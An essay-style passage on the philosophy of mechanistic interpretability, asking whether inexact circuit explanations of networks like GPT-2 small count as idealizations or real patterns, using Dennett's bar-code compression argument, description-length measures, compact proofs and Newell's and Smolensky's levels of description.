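The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma. Suppose an attention head at the last token gives "Mary" a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The weight on "Mary" is then 148.4 ÷ 161.4, or 92 percent. A score of 10 would raise it to 99.9 percent, and no finite score would make it 100 percent. Describing the head as a lookup is strictly false but nearly right, and we can easily measure the error.

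Now suppose that two of the 14 tokens each score 5. Each gets a weight of 48 percent, and raising both scores to 10 only brings the weights closer to 50 percent, so a lookup that returns one item is a bad description however high the scores are. Nainani and colleagues found something similar in the indirect object identification circuit. When both names occur twice, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between them, so the lookup description, which works on ordinary prompts, fails.

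The three-step algorithm contains a different sort of error. Its second step removes any name that occurs twice, while the network seems to suppress repeated names to varying degrees. Nobody introduced this error to simplify a known mechanism; researchers found it only when they tried new prompts. If someone offered the algorithm as a description of the network, the second step was a mistake and not an idealization, at least on definitions that require intent. The step becomes an idealization when someone who knows about the mistake keeps using the algorithm because it is simple.

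### Comparing circuits with idealized models

The idealization reply to the argument from inexactness can be put like this:

1. A model can explain a system even though it contains falsehoods, if they are idealizations of an acceptable kind.
2. The falsehoods in a circuit or its algorithm are idealizations of an acceptable kind.
3. So these falsehoods do not stop the circuit from explaining the network.

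Nearly all the philosophers above could accept the first premise on some reading of "explain" and "acceptable". The second premise is harder to defend. A physicist who uses the small-angle formula knows which statement is false, how large the error is at each angle and how to correct it. For the indirect object identification circuit, researchers know that the circuit falls 0.46 short of the full model under one method of ablation, but they don't know what the heads outside the circuit contribute to that gap.

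A model can apparently explain something without anyone having this much knowledge of what it distorts. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, dates from the 1660s, long before anyone could have calculated the effects of forces between molecules. Even so, the law seems to have already explained why a balloon expands as it rises. Not knowing about a circuit's errors doesn't make them harmful, but they may be harmful anyway. Interpretability researchers therefore have to find out where a circuit fails, as Boyle's successors did with his law.

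They could try to remove the idealization step by step, as the series does for the pendulum. They can always do this by putting the missing heads back until the whole network is running again. But the error does not shrink steadily, since the naive 13-head circuit matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did. Putting heads back also doesn't correct the algorithm, because a longer list of heads doesn't explain what the heads do.

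Physicists keep using the ideal gas law although they have better equations, whereas interpretability researchers often use an inexact algorithm because the only better description they have is the full trace of the network's arithmetic. Their continued use of the algorithm is therefore not much evidence that its falsehoods are useful.

Strevens's condition can still justify some omissions, depending on what we want to explain. If we want to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" on a typical prompt, the heads outside the circuit make no difference, because the logit difference is positive with or without their normal activity. They do make a difference if we want to explain why the logit difference is 3.56. The same is true of the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit.

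*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes this defense of idealizations as the standard view, and quotes Strevens's statement that idealized models distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target". However, the defense assumes that the contributions of a system's relevant features can be isolated from those of its irrelevant ones, as *Models Don't Decompose That Way* points out. Backup heads are a clear problem for this assumption. Whether they make a difference depends on whether the name movers are working, so no single list of relevant heads holds for every intervention.

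Potochnik's more permissive view helps with factors that researchers knowingly set aside. Mean ablation, for example, is acceptable for explaining how the model chooses between names, but not for explaining why it outputs a name at all. But her standard also requires the departure from truth to be insignificant for the purpose, and we can't judge that for an error nobody has located. Potochnik adds that a good idealization is informative about the thing it misrepresents. A biologist who assumes that successful strategies simply spread, ignoring how animals inherit them, conveys that the real mode of inheritance doesn't interfere with the pattern. Similarly, someone who explains the network with a mean-ablated circuit implies, perhaps falsely, that variation in the other heads doesn't interfere with the algorithm.

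So the second premise is true of some falsehoods in circuit research but unsupported for others. Treating attention as a lookup is a good idealization on ordinary prompts, because researchers can measure the weights and know of a kind of prompt where the description fails. An unexplained remainder isn't an idealization just because a circuit leaves it out.

### Telling idealization from deception

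Sullivan addresses a similar problem in explainable AI, a broader field that includes methods for explaining single decisions. One such method, LIME, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear formula. It might, for example, give high debt as the main reason the model rejected a loan application. Critics object that such explanations must be wrong, because the model does not use the simple formula.

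Sullivan discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's (2022) defence of these methods, which compares them with minimalist idealizations. The methods simplify the model, indicate which features made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern that led to the decision. Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but she points out that Fleisher argues from what the methods aim to do and does not show that particular methods succeed.

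Her example of a failed idealization is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. The error mattered because the model was supposed to compare these sources, and the simplification affected them unequally.

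The indirect object identification circuit has a similar flaw on prompts where both names occur twice, because it cannot detect the second "Mary". The circuit is supposed to explain how the model compares the two names, but this omission determines the result of the comparison in advance. The same omission does no harm on ordinary prompts.

Sullivan evaluates an idealization in four stages. Researchers should identify its purpose, say what practice it belongs to and what justifies that practice, turn the ideals of the practice into rules they can test, and check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. For minimalist idealization she considers three rules. In her notation, b is the original model, e is the explanation and X is the full set of input features:

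- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- **Prob:** whichever rule we choose must hold with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan didn't design these rules for circuits, but they are easy to adapt. For the map rule, we can count the name with the higher logit as the model's answer. On ordinary prompts, the three-step algorithm always gives the right name, and GPT-2 small gives that name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. The two therefore agree often enough to pass the probabilistic version of the rule with a threshold of 99 percent, but not the strict version. The best of the methods Sullivan reviews approached 85 percent agreement with the models they explained. But the map rule compares only outputs, and Sullivan points out that it doesn't check whether an explanation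 identifies the right reasons.

For a circuit, the elimination rule would require that removing any set of outside heads leaves the answer unchanged. Standard faithfulness tests check only one such set, by removing all the outside heads together. Suppose one outside head adds 4 to the logit difference and another subtracts 4. Removing both leaves the logit difference at 3.56, but removing only the first lowers it to −0.44 and changes the answer. The 118 outside heads have about 3 × 10^35 subsets, so researchers can test only a sample or search for the worst cases.

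The probabilistic version makes both rules easier to satisfy, and Sullivan thinks it may be good enough for debugging a model. It is less suitable for a person who wants to know the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. She doubts that even a probability of 0.8 would support a strong causal claim. That probability is how often an explanation gives the right result, so her doubt doesn't apply directly to the circuit's 87 percent.

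Finally, the same circuit could be a reasonable idealization for a researcher and misleading for a policymaker. People who use the ideal gas law generally know enough physics to recognise its false assumptions. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may know that a faithfulness score depends on the ablation method, and that the unexplained MLP blocks were left running. A policymaker who reads that a circuit "explains 87 percent" of a behaviour probably does not know this.

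Sullivan also suggests combining several imperfect explanations, in the spirit of multiple-model idealization, so that each could meet a less demanding rule. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and she cites evidence that giving users several explanations can confuse them.

### Explanations that name actual parts

A mechanist might reject the comparison with gases. Mechanistic explanations describe a system's parts, what they do and how their organization produces the phenomenon. Rabiza applies this idea to deep learning, where the parts may be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activation. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers contrast such explanations with merely descriptive models, which don't try to capture a system's causal structure. On this view, a simpler system that behaves like the network explains nothing about it unless both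 work the same way.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define the field so that an explanation belongs to it only if it is about the model itself (not a larger product built around it), describes the causal process, is falsifiable and is "ontic", meaning that it consists of real entities. They contrast this with an epistemic explanation, which aims to make something understandable or predictable and may use idealizations that don't correspond to reality. They think epistemic explanations can provide useful rules of thumb but may not be well grounded in reality.

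The ontic requirement leaves some room for the idealization reply. It excludes explanations that depend on something the network doesn't contain, such as a device for deleting names, but a description can name real parts and still be inexact about what they do. The heads in the indirect object identification circuit, for example, are real parts of GPT-2 small, and researchers can find each one and intervene on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for inexact descriptions by defining "explanatory faithfulness" as the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation gives at each layer closely match the network's own.

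Norton's discussion of abandoned theories suggests how a name can refer to something real even when the theory describes it falsely. Eighteenth-century scientists explained heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. An antirealist would say that the theory described nothing real, even inexactly. A realist can reply that "caloric" referred to what we now call heat, in situations where heat isn't converted to work or work to heat. The realist's case is much easier to make for circuits. Since the work of Nainani and colleagues, the account of how "S-inhibition heads" suppress a name has changed, but the term still refers to the same components.

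The requirement to describe the causal process is harder for circuits to meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to give a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. Few if any published circuits for language models meet this standard. The indirect object identification circuit relies on MLP blocks that nobody has explained, and attribution graphs do not explain the attention patterns they use. If the definition is read strictly, it excludes most of the field's results and describes a goal of the field.

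Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't seem to want such a strict reading. They quote a maxim by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". They add that the right precision, and even the right way to measure it, depend on what the interpreter wants to do. Guarantees about a safety-critical system require more precision than rough steering does. So for them, much as for Potochnik, the purpose determines how much error is tolerable. They still differ from Potochnik on what a good explanation may refer to. Potochnik would allow a fictional system if it reveals the right pattern, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count the result as mechanistic interpretability.

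### True of the network or of a simpler system

If an algorithm is an idealization in Norton's sense, it is exactly true of some simpler system, such as a program that deletes repeated names, and only approximately true of the network. The formal framework leads to the same conclusion, since causal abstraction either holds exactly or does not hold. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a "hard" equivalence.

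The ablated network is a good stand-in for the real one on ordinary prompts but a bad one on prompts that also repeat the right name. Researchers can't tell how far the resemblance extends by studying the ablated network alone, so they have to go back to the real one.

Potochnik offers a way to say something true about the network itself. She argues that we can't know that PV = nRT for the gas in a balloon, because it isn't strictly true, but we can know that the gas embodies the pattern the law describes. Similarly, GPT-2 small does not delete repeated names, but it may still embody a causal pattern in which repeating one name makes it favour the other. The interventions on the S-inhibition heads support this, since changing the information about which name is repeated can reverse the answer.

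In Potochnik's view, this doesn't make the idealized explanation true, because we wanted to explain the network and part of the explanation is still false of it. The claim about the pattern is separate and can be true without qualification.

The claim that a network embodies a pattern is only as informative as the standard for embodying one. Potochnik allows patterns to have exceptions and a limited scope. If there were no limit on how many exceptions a pattern could have or how narrow its scope could be, any network would embody any pattern. A defender of the three-step algorithm therefore needs a way to weigh its exceptions against what it gets right.

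## Real patterns: compression that tolerates error

A defender of the three-step algorithm needs a way to weigh its exceptions against its successes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed measuring both in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs and desires are real, given that neuroscientists may never find anything in the brain that neatly corresponds to them. He argued that beliefs are real in the same sense as a pattern in noisy data, and he began with patterns simple enough that their bits can be counted.

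### Bar code with noise

Dennett had a program print six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which produced five black squares separated by white gaps, a pattern he called "bar code". The program also added random noise, ranging from 1 percent in frame D to 50 percent in frame F, where nobody can see the squares.

The simplest way to send someone a frame is to state the colour of each dot in turn. This "bit map" takes 900 bits and works for any frame, with or without a pattern. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map. The description may contain errors as long as it also includes the corrections:

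total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections

Suppose the rule for bar code takes 50 bits. If a share p of the dots break the rule, and nothing else distinguishes them, the corrections take an average of H(p) bits per dot:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 1 percent noise, H is 0.081, so 900 dots need 73 bits of corrections. At 50 percent, H is 1, and correcting a dot takes as many bits as stating its colour.

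| Frame | Noise | Corrections | Total with a 50-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 bits | 123 bits |
| B | 10% | 422 bits | 472 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 730 bits | 780 bits |
| E | 33% | 823 bits | 873 bits |
| F | 50% | 900 bits | 950 bits |

Bar code is therefore a real pattern in every frame except F. This result depends on writing the corrections efficiently. Dennett describes them as a list of dot numbers, and each number up to 900 takes about 10 bits. The 90 exceptions in frame B would then take 900 bits on their own, and only frame D would pass. His criterion avoids this problem because it requires only that a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

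A weak pattern can also fail the test on a small sample but pass it on a larger one. At 40 percent noise, one frame would take 924 bits, more than the bit map's 900. Ten such frames would take 8,789 bits instead of 9,000, because the sender states the rule only once.

Ordinary image files behave similarly. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six images containing increasing amounts of noise. Each image was 65 KB before compression. Afterwards, the cleanest was 1 KB, the next four were 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest was still 65 KB.

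Dennett says we can list all the exceptions to a pattern, state only how common they are, or ignore them. Interpretability researchers do all three. Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors in their graphs as error nodes. Researchers who report only an interchange intervention accuracy give just the rate of failure, and those who say simply that a network runs an algorithm ignore the failures.

### Two patterns in the same data

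Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time, which is the error rate of frame E. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is more complicated, but he expects to be wrong only 5 percent of the time. At that rate the corrections for a frame take 258 bits, so Brown's description is shorter than Jones's if Brown's rule takes less than about 615 bits.

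Dennett doesn't conclude that Jones's pattern is an illusion. Both men make money, and Jones may make more because his bets are quicker to work out. Which pattern to use depends on how much money errors lose and how much work the calculations take.

He then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their predictions usually agree, but when they differ, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is. If there is no pattern in who is right, neither can use his mistakes to improve his account. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then show which account describes Ella's real beliefs, even if the two disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. In a footnote he applies the same reasoning to machines. Two people may agree exactly about what a device will do but attribute different programs to it, and so disagree about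 which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it really runs has no answer.

If that were true of neural networks, the real-pattern reply to the argument from inexactness would work for too many algorithms. But Ella's interpreters only watch what she does, whereas interpretability researchers can also examine and alter a network's parts.

### Preferring the shortest description

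The threshold in Dennett's criterion is low. If we add one black dot to bar code at a specified place in a white gap, naming the dot adds about 10 bits to the rule. In frame D, the dot will usually create one more exception, which adds about 7 bits. The total is then about 140 bits, far below 900. By this test, frame D contains hundreds of nearly identical real patterns.

The minimum description length principle is stricter, because it favors only the description with the smallest total length. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes this total as L(M) + L(D|M), the length of a model plus the length of the data given the model. Bar code beats the version with an extra dot even if that dot is black in frame D, because naming the dot in the rule takes more bits than correcting it. Isolated exceptions therefore stay out of the rule,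 but exceptions that share a feature belong in it if stating the feature takes fewer bits than correcting them.

This helps with the network that follows the pair-matching algorithm M except on the input 0,1,0,1. There are 512 possible swaps of M's two intermediate variables, and listing their results takes 512 bits. Suppose M takes 50 bits to describe, and a detector in the network reverses the answer whenever the base input is 0,1,0,1. M then fails on 32 swaps. If we treat these failures as noise and correct them individually, the total is 223 bits, so M is a real pattern on Dennett's criterion. But we could instead add an instruction to M to reverse the answer on that input, which might take 14 bits. The total would then be 64 bits, with no corrections needed. The amended algorithm is the better description because the failures all have the same cause.

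The result is different if the data consist only of the network's 16 normal outputs. Listing them takes 16 bits, so M, which takes 50 bits, doesn't compress them even if the network follows M perfectly.

Researchers can also compare only the descriptions they have thought of. Gładziejewski illustrates the principle with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each wrong digit and nothing for the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, or 12. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 plus 2, or 10. Copying the whole string takes 16, so the second model is the best of these three. But repeating 01101110 twice reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8. A better model is easy to miss even in a 16-digit string, and no general procedure can find the shortest description of every string.

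### Gliders

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each tick, a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is live, and every other cell is dead. Some groups of cells behave like moving objects. A glider has five live cells and regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows about gliders can predict a lot without working out every cell, but only if the gliders don't run into other live cells, which can destroy them.

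The rule for single cells has no exceptions, so when a prediction about gliders fails, it fails because it left something out, not because the grid is random. The same is true when an algorithm mispredicts a neural network's behavior, because the network's arithmetic is normally deterministic too.

The example also reveals a gap in the compression criterion. A bit map of a 100 by 100 grid over 400 ticks takes 4 million bits, but the 10,000-bit starting state and the rule together give the whole history without error. Once we have the rule, describing the grid in terms of gliders mainly reduces the computation needed and does little to shorten the description. Dennett seems to have computation in mind when he describes a vast Life configuration that plays chess. An observer who recognises the game can predict the next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells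 over many thousands of ticks.

Similarly, a network's weights and its input determine all its internal values. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. An algorithm can't shorten an exact description that already includes the weights. It can only replace the weights in an inexact description or reduce the work of predicting what the network will do.

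Linguists and philosophers have argued about how well the Game of Life works as an analogy for language models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, treat grammatical categories such as "subject" as real patterns in the behaviour of brains and networks whose underlying workings are messy. In a commentary published with the article, Nefdt and Ladyman object that this reverses Dennett's Game of Life example, in which complex behaviour emerges from simple rules. They also ask whether the patterns are in linguistic output or in cognition.

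Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison, because with beliefs the lower level is the complicated one. They add that no circuit in a brain or a large network will implement a function exactly and without loss. They think a pattern can be real without mapping neatly onto any single mechanism. This is a reasonable defence of grammar, but it helps less with circuits, because attributing an algorithm to a circuit means claiming that particular parts carry out its steps.

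### Sharp edges from a blurred process

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a clean version of the pattern, which noise then obscures. Frames A to F fit this description because the program that made them contains an exact rule for bar code.

Dennett made another set of frames in almost the opposite way. He scattered black dots in five bell-shaped clusters with blurred edges, then repeatedly picked a random vertical line of three dots and gave all three the majority colour. This sharpened the clusters into something like bar code, although no step specified sharp squares. A careful observer can tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the second process more often puts an edge one dot away from where it should be. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code.

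In the indirect object identification circuit, graded suppression of repeated names looks like deletion on ordinary prompts, much as the blurred process looks like bar code. Prompts that repeat both names reveal which process is at work, as the misplaced edges do for bar code. We can follow Dennett's advice and talk about deletion to predict the network's behavior on ordinary prompts. But to know which algorithm the network runs, we have to distinguish deleting a name from suppressing it.

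### Projectible and not redundant

Ladyman and Don Ross had earlier set out stricter conditions in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a real pattern to be projectible, so that it supports predictions about cases beyond the data in which it was found. It must also be non-redundant, carrying some information that no more economical pattern provides. They measure economy by "logical depth" instead of length alone. Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce the data from a nearly shortest program, so it takes account of the computation that gliders save.

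Ladyman and Ross give a deliberately absurd example of redundancy, an object made up of someone's left nostril, the capital of Namibia and a trumpet solo by Miles Davis. Anything we could predict from the combination, we could predict from the three items separately. They also make what exists relative to scale, so a pattern may be real at one scale and absent at another. (For physics, Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that real patterns only partly explain how the objects at different scales are related.)

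The logic task that Li and colleagues studied shows why redundancy matters. Their false hypothesis that one direction carried the answer correctly predicted about 78 percent of swaps, so correcting its errors takes 760 bits per 1,000 swaps. Recording the results without a hypothesis would take about 954 bits, slightly under 1,000 because the network answers True more often than False. Over enough swaps, the false hypothesis saves more bits than it takes to state, so it describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. It fails Ladyman and Ross's conditions, however, because the hypothesis that the direction carries only o3 is just as short and also explains the failures, which makes the original redundant.

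Projectibility limits the three-step algorithm, which holds for new names, places and objects but not for prompts in which both names occur twice.

A projectible description still need not match the mechanism. Nefdt and Ladyman hold that a model can represent the "modal structure" of something, roughly what would happen under various conditions, even if the match is approximate and incomplete, and that several models can each capture a different aspect of it. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models capture some of the modal structure of human language even if they do not reveal all its causal structure or its mechanisms. Similarly, an algorithm might correctly predict a network's outputs over a wide range of inputs even though the network computes them differently.

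### What should the algorithm compress?

A more general difficulty with Dennett's view is that a simple model may not be a compressed one. He treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for calling such patterns real. The difficulty is clear with circuits, because nobody could recover GPT-2 small's internal activity from the three-step algorithm, whereas a compressed image file can restore every pixel. The algorithm is short partly because it predicts only one name for each prompt.

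If those names are the only data, the algorithm compresses them very well. Recording which of two names the model ranks higher on 100,000 prompts takes 100,000 bits. The rule "the name that occurs only once" is right 99.3 percent of the time, and correcting its errors takes about 6,000 bits. This is clearly a real pattern, but a person equally good at the task would produce it too, so it may reflect the task more than the network. A rule that finds the repeated name by its position would give the same answers and need the same corrections. Compression can distinguish two algorithms with the same outputs only by the length of their rules, and the network may not use the shorter rule.

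Adding the network's internal activity to the data helps distinguish algorithms, because different algorithms can leave different traces. Millhouse points out that even processing time might separate some of them, but he objects that Dennett never explains how rich the data must be before we can draw conclusions about what exists. Activity also contains a lot that the algorithm doesn't use. Identifying one token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 can take 16 bits, while recording whether the token is a repeat takes at most one bit. Someone who wanted only to compress the activity would gain much more from recording the token's identity, even where the answer depends on the repetition.

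Responses to interventions are better data for this purpose. Suppose a network does the pair-matching task with 0s and 1s, and researchers want to know whether one group of units carries the result of comparing the first pair or the total number of 1s, which is even exactly when the right answer is 1. They run the network on 0,0,0,0 and copy in the units' activity from a run on 0,1,0,1. The answer should change from 1 to 0 if the units carry the comparison, but stay 1 if they carry the total, because two is even.

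Raphaël Millière defends this use of interventions in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. He agrees that linguistic structure is a real pattern but finds the notion too liberal, since many stable statistical regularities would qualify. He therefore treats algorithms as a special class of real patterns, namely causal models that still hold under interventions. This fits Dennett's remark that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing variables. Interventions also resolve some cases of Dennett's puzzle about two programs for one machine, although rival circuits can sometimes pass the same tests.

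### The cost of the mapping

Interventions narrow the choice of algorithm only if the mapping from activity to variables is not too complicated. Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* ranks rival interpretations of a system by the complexity of the mappings they need. These mappings must also hold for states the system could have been in but was not. In a passage quoted in Geometry Matters, Millhouse says that a mapping tends to be simple when the physical states for one computational state are similar to each other and different from the rest. On this view, a pattern is less real if it takes more interpretation to find.

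For circuits, this suggests adding a third term to the total:

total length = algorithm + mapping + corrections

The mapping can be the largest term. A single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream consists of 768 numbers, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. Suppose an algorithm takes 50 bits and correctly predicts 95 percent of 10,000 swaps, so that the corrections take 2,864 bits. The total is 9,058 bits, only slightly less than the 10,000 needed to list the results. With 1,000 swaps, the mapping alone would be about six times as long as the list. A high accuracy on a few hundred swaps may therefore come from the search for a direction and not from the algorithm. Futrell and Mahowald likewise warn that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there. Testing the direction on new swaps guards against this and is a test of projectibility.

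All these lengths depend on the language of the descriptions, which Millhouse also discusses. In a language with its own symbol for bar code, the rule could take one bit instead of 50. According to a theorem of information theory, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This amount hardly matters for large data sets, but for the 512 swaps in the pair-matching task it could be longer than the entire list, so the figures of 223 and 64 bits are meaningful only under the assumptions behind them. The comparison between them is more robust, because both descriptions contain M.

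### Description length for autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. Researchers usually train these autoencoders to reproduce a model's activity accurately with as few active features as possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that this favours enormous dictionaries of very specialised features. They propose instead to count the bits needed to communicate the activity.

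A larger dictionary can give a sparser but longer description of an activity vector. The description has to specify which features are active and how strongly. Suppose each strength takes 8 bits. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, identifying one takes 14 bits, so if 50 are active, the description takes 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. A dictionary of about a million features might need only 45 active ones for the same accuracy, but identifying each takes 20 bits, so the description takes 45 × 28 = 1,260 bits.

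Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their approach on images of handwritten digits. Features that stood for substantial line segments gave better descriptions than memorised whole digits or tiny fragments. This is encouraging because people would also describe a digit by its strokes. The researchers argue that for features to be interpretable, people must also be able to understand each one separately and then add up the results. A very short code might lack this property, just as a compressed file is short but unreadable. Their measure is based on the network's activity, not on interventions, so it can't show that the network uses the features that score best.

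### Compact proofs and structureless error

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured compression differently in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short sequence, and tried to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the sequence, there are about 16.8 million inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of how it works.

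A proof can be shorter if it uses the mechanism. In these networks, an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can check that larger numbers attract enough extra attention and that the network copies whatever it attends to, without going through every sequence. If the account of the mechanism is inaccurate, the proof has to allow for the discrepancy and guarantees a lower accuracy. The length of the proof and the weakness of its guarantee correspond roughly to the rule and the corrections in a two-part code.

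Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. This supports the idea that compression can measure understanding. A proof also covers every input, unlike a faithfulness score. However, the evidence comes from very small networks doing one simple task.

The main obstacle they identified was what they call structureless error. After they described a matrix of weights by a simple pattern, the remainder had no structure that a proof could exploit. The remainder might do little harm on typical inputs because its effects partly cancel out, but a proof can't assume this cancellation. It must either calculate the effects in detail, which makes it long, or allow for the worst case. Worst-case errors also compound from one step to the next. If four successive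 multiplications could each be 10 percent too large, the proof has to allow for a result 46 percent too large (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

Unstructured errors therefore matter less for a pattern than for a proof. Noise in the bar code frames doesn't count against the rule, because no better rule would predict it. But unstructured error makes a proof longer, because no short argument shows that the error stays small. A network could follow an algorithm closely enough for the algorithm to be a real pattern, even if nobody could use the algorithm to give a short proof that the network works.

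## Levels of description that hold only approximately

A proof about a neural network has to allow for small errors that compound from one step to the next. A digital computer performs billions of steps a second, but its errors rarely compound because engineers design the parts to remove them. A description of the computer in 0s and 1s is therefore almost exactly true. The gas laws leave out most of what the molecules do, but they hold well within limits, even though nobody designed gases to follow them. An algorithm attributed to a trained network might resemble either case.

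### Levels that engineers build

In one long-used family of computer chips, a logic gate must output at least 2.4 volts for a 1 and at most 0.4 volts for a 0. The next gate treats anything above 2.0 volts as a 1 and anything below 0.8 volts as a 0. Interference can therefore shift a signal by up to 0.4 volts without changing how the next gate treats it. That gate's own output is again within the stricter limits, so the disturbance goes no further.

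Engineers can add redundancy where they need more protection. If three copies of a calculation each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, and the machine takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong about three times in a million runs.

In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), the computer scientist Allen Newell describes a computer as a stack of levels, with devices such as transistors at the bottom, then electrical circuits, then logic, then programs. Each level has its own components and laws. Programmers can work without knowing about circuits, and engineers can explain every operation in a program in terms of logic. Newell still calls these levels approximations, because errors at a lower level spread upwards and cause behaviour that the higher level cannot explain.

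Newell also points out that a system that can be described at one level may have no description at the next. An audio amplifier, for example, is an electrical circuit, but its voltages vary smoothly and don't stand for 0s and 1s. He concludes that levels reflect how a machine is built and are "not just a point of view". By the same reasoning, a trained network can always be described by its weights, but there may be no short algorithm that describes it.

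Newell proposed a further level above programs, the knowledge level. At this level, we predict what an agent will do from its goals and knowledge, by assuming that it chooses actions it knows will achieve its goals. Newell calls the level "radically incomplete". An agent described this way knows everything that follows from what it knows, so a person who had just read some mathematical axioms would already know all the theorems. The knowledge level is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but bad for predicting whether they will remember a phone number they have just looked up.

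Newell worried that calling a theory an approximation could be a "general purpose dodge" that excuses any failure. He answered that AI researchers also had a program-level account of how an agent searches for a solution, which explains why the agent overlooks some consequences of what it knows.

For the indirect object identification circuit, the description "the model deletes repeated names" partly passes the same test. A more detailed account, in which the model suppresses repeated names by degrees, explains why that description works on ordinary prompts but fails when both names occur twice. For many circuits, though, the only lower-level account is the network's full arithmetic, which reproduces the failures without explaining them.

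### Levels that nobody built

Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. The number in the left half will typically differ from 50 by about 5, which is 10 percent of 50. For N molecules, the typical deviation is 1/√N of the expected number. Half a litre of air contains about 10²² molecules, so the typical deviation is around one part in 100 billion. Because so many small deviations cancel out, laws about density and pressure are reliable without safety margins.

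The equations for airflow have clearer limits. They treat air as a continuous substance, although its molecules travel about 70 nanometres between collisions at sea level. That distance is negligible next to an aircraft wing, so the equations work. They fail in a gap 50 nanometres wide, where molecules hit the walls more often than each other. An engineer can predict this failure without an experiment, from the ratio of the distance between collisions to the width of the gap.

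Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that descriptions of neural networks in terms of symbols and rules are only approximately right. (Connectionism models the mind with such networks.) If a computer runs a program made of symbols and rules, we can predict its behaviour exactly from those rules and ignore the lower levels, but to predict a connectionist network exactly, we need the activity of its individual units. Smolensky compared the relation between the symbolic description and the network to that between classical and quantum mechanics.

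One of his examples is a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others represent combinations that the laws of physics allow, such as higher resistance, unchanged current and higher voltage. No unit represents Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). The units change their values hundreds of times before settling on an answer that fits the allowed combinations as well as possible.

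With a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always gives the correct answer, as if it were applying Ohm's law. It settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a program that applies rules one by one. With less time, it makes more mistakes. If the question contains contradictory information, the network's answer violates Ohm's law but satisfies as many constraints as it can.

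"The network applies Ohm's law" is therefore true within limits that Smolensky could state in advance, and he could also explain why it fails outside them. He thought this was an important job for theories of networks. It was unusually easy here because the researchers had built the network's expertise in by hand. (In later work, Smolensky developed a formal framework in which networks combine a strict grammar with imperfect performance.)

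### Can an approximate level explain anything?

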